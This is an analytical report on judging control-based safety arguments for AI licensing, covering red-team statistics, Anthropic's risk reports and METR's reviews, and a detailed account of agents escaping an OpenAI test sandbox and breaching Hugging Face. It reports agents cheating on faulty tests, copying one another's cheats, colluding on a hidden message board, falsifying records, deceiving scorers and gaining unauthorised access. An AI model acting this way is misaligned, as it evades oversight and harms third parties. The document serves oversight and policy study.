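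An untrusted monitor's good record in ordinary tests is weak evidence, because it might report every attack during testing and then let a real one through. Shah and colleagues suggest using only weaker, trusted models as monitors, or adding measures to prevent collusion. They also want the applicant to justify which models it trusts and what each team in the evaluation may do. Because the red team controls every untrusted model, it can make an untrusted monitor cooperate with the attack. If the safeguards still hold, the reviewer has evidence that does not depend on assuming the monitor won't collude. If the applicant instead classes the monitor as trusted, the test covers attempts to fool the monitor but not the possibility that it colludes.

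### What a clean result proves

Suppose a red team makes 3,000 independent attempts to defeat a set of safeguards, and all of them fail. If the success rate were 0.1% per attempt, the chance of 3,000 failures in a row would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The reviewer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 0.1%, but not that it is zero. Statisticians have a shortcut for this calculation called the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper bound at about 3/*n* after *n* attempts with no successes.

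Even a low success rate per attempt can create a large risk if a model makes many attempts in real use. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent attempts is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The true rate may be far lower, and the model may never attack, but the clean result does not rule out a risk this high. To keep the risk over 1,000 attempts below 0.1%, the rate per attempt would have to be about one in a million, and the red team would need about three million trials without a successful attack to show this. Kaur uses 100,000 trials as an illustrative limit on what is feasible.

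An applicant can more easily reduce the number of attempts. If the developer reliably stops the model after its first attempt, the same 3,000 trials support a limit of 0.1% for the whole licence period. This works only if the developer notices the first attempt, so the applicant needs evidence of how often attempts are detected as well as how often they succeed.

The 3,000 trials must also be independent, and they rarely are. Kaur counts an expert's hundred approaches as one trial if each is based on what happened in the last. Automated tests can produce thousands of attempts, but many will be variations on the same idea. A standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of variations on each idea and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 variations and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 3,000 attempts count as only about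 880 independent trials. The upper bound on the success rate rises to roughly 0.34% per attempt, and at that rate the chance of at least one success in 1,000 real attempts is about 97%. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation, but clustering always makes a test with no successes less informative.

Running more trials can't make up for tests that don't resemble real use. Kaur gives the extreme case of a failure that almost never occurs under test conditions but almost always occurs in use. A red team could run a million trials without a failure and learn nothing about it. The 0.1% bound applies to the kinds of attack the red team tried, and the reviewer needs a separate reason to believe that real attacks would be similar.

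### When failures are not independent

Dependence also matters after the developer has its licence. In another constructed example, a monitor catches 80% of attempts and the model makes three. If the monitor's misses are independent, the chance that it misses all three is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If every attempt exploits the same blind spot, the monitor misses either all of them or none, so that chance is 20%. With ten attempts, the chance of missing them all falls to about one in ten million if the misses are independent, but stays at 20% if the attempts share a blind spot.

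Even this 20% assumes that the model finds the blind spot by luck. A model that knew where the blind spot was would escape detection every time. If the first act does irreversible harm, the chance of escape is 20% whether or not later misses would be independent, because there may be no later attempts to expose the model.

An average catch rate of 80% is compatible with all of these cases, so a reviewer needs to know whether the monitor's misses are scattered or concentrated in one kind of attack. Clymer and colleagues make a similar point with a car that has a separate brake system for each tyre. The driver can still stop if one cable snaps, but not if something disables all the brakes at once. They want developers to measure how often individual AI systems misbehave and show that such failures are unlikely to coincide by chance. Developers then have to look for reasons the failures might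 coincide anyway. For example, an agent may find a way to fool all of its monitors, or the agents may influence one another.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested that influence in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents drawn from six frontier models. The agents received programming problems in which one of the tests used to check their code contained a wrong answer. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail that test, or report the problem. Writing code specially to pass the faulty test counted as cheating, and the instructions forbade it.

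Seven percent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams that shared a record of earlier work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, compared with 4% of agents whose record contained only honest work. If three teammates each had a 4% chance of cheating, independently of the others, all three would be expected to cheat about once in 16,000 times. If each has seen an accepted cheat, the estimate is about 83% (0.94³).

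Catching the cheat did not stop it from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw them cheated anyway. This matters for any control argument that assumes an incident ends when a monitor blocks it, because other agents may learn from the blocked action if it stays in a shared record. Vaid did not test whether deleting the action from the record would help.

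Cheating also spread when nobody had labelled it as accepted. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents, and let every agent see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. After three rounds, the share of cheaters was 30% where the honest agents stayed silent and 12% where they posted warnings. When the agents moved on to a second problem, however, none of them cheated.

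Other evidence suggests that the effect also occurs outside Vaid's experiments. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a platform that automatically added accepted mathematical proofs to a shared library, where agents looking for good techniques found fraudulent ones. The cause is harder to establish in a different group of agents because, as the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes, agents probably found the message board that spread bad behaviour only if they were already looking for ways to cheat. Vaid avoids this difficulty in most of the experiments by deciding which agents saw a cheat.

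Vaid's agents were passing a faulty test, not trying to defeat a monitor or cause a catastrophe, and about 80% of them came from a single model. Results also differed greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. A reviewer should not apply the 94% figure to another system, but should also not assume that agents act independently.

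Vaid's results make it more plausible that many agents would attack at about the same time, using a method that one of them had found to work. They do not change the chance that a single attack succeeds, because a control argument already assumes that the model will attack. Vaid recommends that evaluations let agents see one another's graded work. In a control evaluation, the red team would have to test groups of stand-ins with the same shared records and messages that the licensed agents will have, and count each group as one trial.

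## How have developers and outside reviewers used such arguments?

The closest thing to a real licence application so far is a series of risk reports from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In each report, the company estimates how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe and explains why. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has reviewed several of the reports. Anthropic combines claims about what its models cannot do with evidence that they behave well and a description of its safeguards, and has never relied on a control argument alone. The balance among these has shifted as the models have become more capable.

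### The pilot of October 2025

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a set of voluntary rules for managing dangerous capabilities. In 2025 it required the company to write an "affirmative case" for any model that passed a certain threshold, explaining how the company had reduced the risks from misaligned goals to an acceptable level. No model had passed the threshold yet, but Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, describe a practice run on Claude Opus 4. They called it a risk report, not a safety case, because they estimated the existing risk without arguing that it fell below a preset level. A regulator would have to set that level before it could base a decision on the estimate.

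The pilot covered sabotage, meaning misaligned actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Bowman and colleagues put the risk at "very low, but not completely negligible".

Anthropic's report relied on three general claims about Opus 4, which METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examines in turn. The first was that the model was unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that needed more than tens of minutes of unsupervised work. The second was that on complex tasks it could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when told to. The third was that it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one conversation to the next. The first two are inability claims and the third is an alignment claim. Anthropic brought in safeguards later, when it went through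 nine specific routes to harm and estimated the strength of each mitigating factor. The claim about covering tracks also supports the safeguards, since a monitor is of little use against a model that leaves no traces.

METR agreed with the overall conclusion and with Anthropic's assessment of all nine routes. Its main disagreement was about hidden reasoning. A model may need to write down its plan for a complicated act of sabotage, but it may not need to write anything to hold a misaligned goal or to suspect that it is in a test. METR therefore thought that Anthropic might be overconfident both in its monitors and in its evidence of good behaviour. Anthropic had also reasoned that a misaligned model would gain little by pretending to be weak, because a model that looked more capable would get more opportunities for sabotage. METR replied that a patient model might prefer to mislead researchers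 about how fast AI was improving while it waited for a better opportunity.

These objections did not change METR's conclusion, partly because Opus 4 was so limited. Inability was still doing much of the work.

METR had good access for an outside reviewer. Anthropic gave it the unredacted report, an internal critique and sample data from earlier alignment tests, and answered follow-up questions in writing and in interviews. METR asked, among other things, how the company had checked the accuracy of its monitors and whether any employee had raised a whistleblowing complaint about the report. The process also improved the report. An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, while the final version listed nine minor and three significant ones. But the process was slow. The report (Anthropic, 2025) drew largely on evidence from before 20 August, and Anthropic had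 released newer models by the time it published the report on 28 October.

### February 2026: inability takes on a new role

In February, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but conceded that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. It had promised sabotage reports for all models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so it published one for Opus 4.6. A rewritten policy then took effect, requiring the company to regularly publish a risk report covering all its models, including those it uses only internally.

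Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) again rated the risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible", this time based on four claims: experience with earlier models and with training gave little reason to expect dangerous goals; an alignment assessment had found no such goals; the model could not undermine that assessment; and the model had only a limited ability to carry out long tasks or to reason without writing its thoughts down. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 has the same structure.

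In the pilot, Anthropic had argued first that the model was too weak for complex sabotage. Now it began with evidence that the model behaved well. It used the model's limits largely to defend that evidence, by arguing that the model was too weak to fool the tests. Safeguards still supported the case, in a separate discussion of security and monitoring.

Anthropic also explained when this balance would have to change. Serious sabotage would be very unlikely if models could not reliably do complex technical work and people closely reviewed what they did. It would be "highly plausible" if models routinely did the work of senior engineers with little oversight, and its likelihood would then depend on the models' goals and on how well the company monitored them.

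METR agreed with the rating for Opus 4.6 but doubted that the alignment assessment was sensitive enough. The model might have behaved better because it recognised the tests, and METR knew of minor misaligned behaviour that the assessment had missed, which suggested it might have missed more. METR added that it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. A regulator deciding on a first release would not have that evidence.

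METR was more critical of the February section on automated research, in which Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic had surveyed its own staff about the model's abilities, but METR found the sample too small and the questions too coarse, and discovered that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests. The flaws in the report would therefore affect a licensing decision based on the applicant's case, but not one based only on METR's conclusion.

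With the next models, it became harder to argue either inability or good behaviour. The UK's AISI gave Claude Mythos Preview tasks in which sabotage was already under way, to see whether the model would continue it. IST's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, a think-tank analysis, reports that the model continued the sabotage at twice the rate of its predecessors and usually disguised this, but did not start any sabotage unprompted. In June, METR (2026) ran the newer Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities from the results. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on trends and on information from Anthropic.

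### August 2026: eight pathways and three factors

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2", which the company used internally and judged slightly more capable overall. Anthropic considered eight pathways by which a misaligned model might contribute to a catastrophe:

- holding back effort on safety research across many tasks
- deliberately undermining particular pieces of safety research
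- hiding backdoors in code for future misaligned models to use
- poisoning the data on which developers train future models
- copying its own weights out of the company and operating independently
- running inside the company's systems without permission over a long period
- undermining research at other major AI developers
- undermining decisions in major governments

Anthropic then divided misalignment into three kinds. Known misalignment is the kind it has already seen or has other reason to expect. Unknown misalignment is either pervasive, meaning that it appears across such a broad range of inputs that testing would probably reveal it, or context-dependent, meaning that it appears only under conditions that testers could plausibly miss. For each kind, the company multiplied three factors:

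risk = P(misalignment occurs) × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

It gave verbal ratings instead of numbers:

| Kind of misalignment | Likelihood | Expected harm | Would safeguards limit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Already observed | Low | Likely |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very unlikely | No separate rating | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Rated together with harm | Low | Likely |

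Anthropic claims only that its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe in the case of unknown pervasive misalignment, the row closest to the pessimistic assumption behind a control argument. It gives this row a low rating mainly because it thinks such misalignment is very unlikely to exist. If a regulator assumed that it did exist, as a control argument requires, the estimate would depend on the table's weakest claim about safeguards. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz rejects even "somewhat likely". He argues that misalignment this pervasive must already have escaped detection, and that a company is unlikely to have contained something it failed to notice.

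Anthropic's case against context-dependent misalignment relies partly on the arguments that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe by any of the eight pathways, and that current models are not capable enough. Mowshowitz doubts that context-dependent misalignment is much safer than pervasive misalignment, since the context that triggers it could be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it.

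Mowshowitz also objects to the list of pathways. Anthropic argues that the list is sufficient because it has examined each pathway and found the risk low. But preparing for eight named dangers does not show that a developer could handle one it failed to name. A fairer test would measure how well the safeguards work against a danger their designers did not have in mind.

### The central claim and the chain of detection

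Most of these ratings depend on Anthropic's claim that the models "are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning that they are not good at deliberately undermining the oversight Anthropic uses to evaluate and restrain them. In the company's tests, the models were poor at reasoning without writing, keeping a plan out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions and choosing when to misbehave. If the claim is true, the company can treat a lack of observed misconduct as evidence that there is little serious misconduct to find.

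Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now but points out that the evidence comes from tests. A model with strong covert abilities might recognise the tests and hide those abilities. Anthropic lists this possibility among its limitations and accepts that if this claim failed, many of its other claims would too.

Safeguards matter most in Anthropic's argument about reversible harm from its own use of its models. The argument has four steps. A misaligned model would probably have to make many harmful attempts before it caused a catastrophe. Many of those attempts would happen where Anthropic monitors its models. The monitors would probably detect at least one. The company could then probably stop the rest in time.

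This resembles the formula from Clymer and colleagues for a model that keeps trying until someone catches it, but it also accounts for how much the monitors see. Suppose the monitors check a random fraction *f* of the model's actions and recognise a fraction *c* of the harmful ones they check. If the attempts are independent, the chance of detecting at least one of *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *fc*)ⁿ.

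Anthropic's monitoring coverage ranged from all the traffic in one category to 0.02% of the traffic in another, according to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Suppose that the monitors recognise 80% of the harmful actions they check. If they check 25% of actions, they have an 89% chance of detecting at least one of ten attempts. If they check 0.2%, the chance falls to 1.6%, and it takes about 1,400 attempts to reach 90%. The number of attempts that a catastrophe requires therefore matters greatly, but nobody has observed a catastrophe from which to estimate it.

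Detection also has to lead to a response. According to the same summary, a second stage filters out false alarms and passes about 50 cases a week to human reviewers. Mowshowitz doubts that the reviewers would recognise the important case, because developers already see and tolerate a lot of minor misbehaviour, and an early step towards something worse might look similar.

Repeated attempts give a developer more chances to catch a model, but this offers less protection when a single success does irreversible harm, so Anthropic argues that case separately. It focuses on models that copy themselves out of the company or run inside it without permission, and says it would probably catch and contain them. Mowshowitz is not convinced that the company could reliably prevent a future model from escaping, and sees no reason to assume that the harm would be small if Model 2 escaped.

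Theft by humans is another gap in these arguments. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says the company designed its weight security to resist criminals, activists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states using previously unknown attack methods. Anthropic says no frontier developer meets that higher standard. A regulator worried about theft by a state would therefore need a separate argument from any of these companies about what the thief could do with the model.

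### Why the rating changed

In August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". The main reason was an incident during AISI's tests of Mythos 5's hacking skills. The testers had switched off the model's usual cyber safeguards and deliberately given it internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test's intended scope and affected real people and organisations.

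Anthropic had not yet read the transcripts when it published the August report. It thought its formal argument probably still supported "very low", but chose the higher rating because it had become less certain. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision and notes that "very low" was hard to defend anyway. The company rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, one part of the total, as "low".

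The change shows good judgement, but it also shows that the rating is only loosely connected to the argument. An outside event changed the rating but left every step of the argument in place. Neither rating corresponds to a number, so a regulator could not have said in advance whether a company should lose its licence for moving from one to the other.

### Would anyone have noticed?

Seeing no misconduct is evidence of good behaviour only to the extent that monitoring would have caught misconduct. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is doing something seriously wrong. A period with no alarms lowers that estimate to about 1% if the company's monitoring would catch the problem 90% of the time, but only to about 7% if it would catch it 30% of the time.

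Events in 2026 suggest that Anthropic was sometimes much less likely to notice a problem than it assumed. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. In a follow-up letter, the office of US Representative Casar complained that the earliest case had gone undetected for about three months, and that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught it.

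The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed some. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth case, which the company found in August. In that case, which dated from January, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into someone else's system. Anthropic did not know this when it published its sabotage report on the model in February. METR relied partly on the public record of weeks without known incidents, which could not have revealed the break-in.

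In these cases, the operators had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. The cases therefore do not show that the models were plotting. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the cases to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems, namely motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

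The innocent explanation does little to support the argument from silence, however, because the evidence was in the transcripts all along. Even if Anthropic is right that its models lack covert capabilities, it could still be wrong to infer good behaviour from the absence of reports, since misbehaviour can go unreported without being hidden if monitors are not looking.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an incident on one of the company's computing clusters that illustrates the same problem. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task in a sensitive part of the company's systems that the monitors did not cover. The agent started other agents, and one of them deleted a large number of running jobs. People discovered the incident when they noticed the damage. Anthropic believes the deletion was a mistake but cannot confirm this because it has no record of what the agent was doing.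 The company has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the incident, although its monitoring still does not cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters.

A safeguard can also fail in a way that hides the failure. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on some contractors' traffic for eleven months. The fault also stopped Anthropic from recording what the filters would have flagged, so the lack of flags was not evidence that there had been no misuse. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse. These filters were a safeguard against human misuse, but monitors for misaligned models could fail in the same way.

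Searches of this kind can make a lack of known incidents much stronger evidence that none occurred. After finding the fourth break-in, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found the same four incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. Finding them again shows that the method can detect such incidents, but four is a small number, and a search for internet access would not reveal a model that had quietly done poor safety research. For that pathway, the company still relies heavily on the claim that the models cannot hide what they are doing.

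### What the August reviewers could see

METR's reviews of the August report also show how much an outsider's opinion depends on access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as "relatively lightweight". They worked only from the company's internal version of the report, before the closer access that Anthropic announced for METR in October. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review but did neither, and the reviewers did not change any of their conclusions during the publication process. But a review based only on the applicant's own report can test its reasoning much better than its facts, and could not have uncovered the January break-in.

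METR had far more information for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic itself had become less sure. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company admitting that its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in the models' abilities. The disagreement matters for control because a model that can do more of a company's research will have more opportunities to undermine it, and people will check less of the model's work.

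Although the reviewers for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had better access and could state their main conclusions about risk freely, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, on the ground that it could help competitors. Much of that evidence was also open to several interpretations. Outsiders therefore have to take METR's judgement largely on trust. A regulator with the power to see the evidence could check that judgement, but anyone trying to hold the regulator to account still could not.

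### METR's study of four companies

METR has also assessed risk across several companies at once. Its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, was a pilot study of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI used internally between 16 February and 16 March. According to URIBurner's machine-made summary, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, the companies gave METR access, and METR assessed each company as a whole rather than a particular model. Assessing the whole company suits a control argument, which depends on the company's safeguards as much as on its model.

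METR asked whether the agents could start a rogue deployment, in which agents run without the company's permission. It assessed their means, motive and opportunity, the same framework that Delaney and colleagues apply to misbehaving models. According to a second summary, URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a minimal rogue deployment, but not for a highly robust one.

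Several of METR's measurements help explain this conclusion. On means, the agents could complete software tasks that would take a person more than two days, the limit of what METR's test could measure. Only a few months earlier, Anthropic had reassured readers that Opus 4 was unreliable beyond tens of minutes. The change is large, even though the two measures differ. In a test of their ability to subvert safeguards, the agents scored about 72%, compared with about 90% for human experts.

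METR also analysed 44 documented incidents of misalignment and found that 16% of the agents' successes on hard tasks involved cheating. This is weak evidence of motive, because an agent that cheats to finish a task does not necessarily want to escape supervision. On opportunity, monitors caught more than 80% of the bad behaviour in METR's tests, but the scenarios were artificial. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* adds that a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system in February and March and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which the company has since fixed.

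The distinction between minimal and robust deployments matters for a licensing review. An applicant in March 2026 could not credibly have claimed that its safeguards would prevent every unauthorised deployment. It might have claimed that any such deployment would be too fragile to last, but that claim would have depended on what the agents could not yet do, as well as on how well the company could find them and shut them down.

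METR deliberately excluded from its study what it called the indirect undermining of human control. URIBurner describes this as a significant risk that the study does not characterise. Some of Anthropic's eight pathways, such as holding back effort on safety research, seem closer to this category than to a rogue deployment. A company could therefore do well in METR's study and still have a serious gap in its control argument. The part of the finding about inability also goes out of date quickly. By June, METR was reporting that Mythos 5 had solved software tasks that no public model it had previously tested could solve.

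## What did the 2026 Hugging Face incident show about containment?

Two months after METR published its study of AI agents at four companies, agents at one of them, OpenAI, broke out of a test environment and into the computers of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode a "warning shot". The episode also tested the premises of a control argument, because OpenAI had isolation, monitors and a security team, but none stopped the agents in time.

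### What happened

OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. In this test, an agent must exploit a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents worked in sandboxes, virtual computers meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another, but they could all install software from the same internal service. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public.

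Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Began leaving one another messages during a training run | Nothing known |
| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission | A team saw some of this at around that time |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the shared service | Responders traced an alert to the test but let it run |
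| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Opened a security incident, rebuilt the service and resumed testing |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | Nothing known |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Nothing known |
| 19 July | Took administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | Received an alert and began stopping the tests |
| 20–21 July | Lost access as OpenAI shut down the tests | Linked its agents to the break-in, told Hugging Face and went public |

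Three outside researchers reconstructed the agents' behaviour for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the improvised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets at OpenAI, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The damage was far below any threshold for a catastrophe. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data, and Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had altered its public models.

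Hugging Face detected and contained the attack before OpenAI knew about it. Many of the agents stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. Hugging Face also reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI did not receive the decisive alert until later, eight days after the break-in began, and the alert concerned the agents' activity inside OpenAI, not at Hugging Face.

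### Which premise failed?

Isolation failed first, although OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox. The agents got out by combining several previously unknown flaws in the supporting software. In early July the company closed the escape routes it had discovered and restarted its tests, but the agents found another way out within about a day. A licence applicant could have cited the sandbox's validation in good faith, and a reviewer could have accepted it.

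The barrier between agents also failed, which made the group more dangerous than any single agent. METR judges that the agents together achieved goals that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved alone. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in, which fits Vaid's finding that agents copy one another's cheating. A red team that tested one stand-in at a time would have underestimated the group.

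OpenAI also had monitors for written reasoning that might have caught the agents, but it did not run them on these tests. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had concentrated them on internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it considered its riskiest work. The gap was thus partly due to a mistaken judgement about risk.

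OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate may be too favourable, because the company had used findings from its investigation to make the monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour. A fairer test would use an incident that the monitors' designers had never seen.

The agents also made detection easy by writing openly in their reasoning about what they were doing. In every case METR saw where they discussed falsifying their records, they aimed to deceive the automated scorer, rather than people, because they thought the scorer would check their work. They were less open with Hugging Face. One agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to the company's code and gave it a false, harmless-sounding description, which METR calls deceptive. Schulz's argument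 for monitoring written reasoning requires only that a dangerous plan leave a readable trace, and these agents left thousands. A model trying to deceive its developer might reveal less in its reasoning.

Monitors that read a record of a model's actions can also fail if the model falsifies that record. METR found falsified entries in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 agent transcripts it examined, although all of those it noticed were small and obvious experiments. OpenAI states that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs its monitors read. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless the monitors read a different record from the one METR received. A reviewer would need to know whether the model can alter what its monitor reads.

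An earlier alarm would have helped only if someone had acted on it, and OpenAI had already missed several chances to act. One of its teams saw unauthorised messages and internet access in late May. On 27 June, responders investigating an alert found that agents were using the shared service as a message board and a route into the network, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. After the outage in July, the leaders of the response still did not realise what the messages meant.

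This weakness greatly changes the numbers in a control argument. Clymer and colleagues' formula for a model that keeps trying, *s* / (*s* + *c*), assumes that the developer shuts everything down at the first detection. If staff act on only a fraction *r* of detections, the model's chance of eventually succeeding rises to *s* / (*s* + *rc*). Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding and a 20% chance of being detected. A developer that always acts faces a risk of about 5%, while one that acts on a quarter of its detections faces about 17%. Even these estimates assume that the model learns nothing between attempts, but OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when agents were already using the first message board.

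Isolation, monitoring coverage and response all failed. The failed response should worry a reviewer most. Developers add monitors because they expect to miss some flaw in the isolation, and an inspector can find a gap in coverage by asking for a list of everything the company runs. Establishing in advance that staff will recognise an unfamiliar warning and stop an expensive experiment because of it is much harder.

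### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI withdrew the test, locked away the research model and strengthened the isolation of its research systems. It also paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller experiments to check its safeguards and gather evidence of alignment. The run was still on hold when OpenAI published its account on 26 August.

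Reasoning monitors became compulsory for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Fortune (2026) describes this pause as automatic, but according to OpenAI's August accounts, it is up to staff, and the company is still building automatic shutdown. After the decision of 27 June, a reviewer would want to know which description is right.

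OpenAI's monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computation as the work it monitors, which gives a developer short of chips a reason to leave some work unmonitored. If a licence depends on monitoring, it should specify which work the developer must monitor, instead of letting the company decide again what is risky enough to monitor.

Despite the new measures, another internal research model escaped from a restricted training environment on 20 September, and this time a kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI paused training again. A plan to stop a model is weak evidence until someone has shown that it works.

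### The dispute over what the incident proves

Some observers concluded that nobody can reliably contain models this capable. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) quotes Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, asking what to expect from much more powerful models if a developer cannot contain this one. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Booth that companies should improve containment but also prepare for even best practice to fall short. An anonymous OpenAI employee said that models had broken out before and nobody could patch everything a creative AI might do.

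The outside investigators were worried too. Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents improve. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models broke into real systems during tests, so the problem is not limited to OpenAI.

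A reviewer who accepts this reading should assume that the model will sometimes escape. The applicant would then have to show how soon it would notice an escape, what the model could reach, and who could stop it. If the applicant can't show this convincingly, the reviewer should refuse the licence, however good the sandbox looks.

Security specialists were less ready to blame the models' abilities. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to audit high-risk systems such as those in nuclear plants, told Booth that sandboxes are "notoriously insecure". She argued that a sandbox connected to a software download service was never truly sealed. Nuclear plants often physically disconnect high-risk systems from the internet. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports similar criticism from Joshua Saxe, a security entrepreneur, in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*. Saxe thought OpenAI should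 probably have found a way to disconnect the test entirely, though he did not know the details of the set-up. Stephen Casper of Harvard was surprised that OpenAI had only recently begun to monitor whole sequences of actions instead of judging each step by itself.

OpenAI's technical report, published a month later, partly supports these critics. The shared service was the agents' main route to the internet. When the agents took over one of OpenAI's own clusters on 19 July, they relied partly on an already public flaw. On this reading, a control argument could still succeed, but a reviewer should treat the safeguards as unproven until someone has inspected the actual connections, permissions and updates.

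The critics are probably right about this incident, since agents with no shared service would have lost their main way out. But good practice might not contain a stronger model. Complete isolation also interferes with training and testing tasks that need software or web pages from outside. OpenAI had opened the channel for that reason, and other developers will want similar exceptions.

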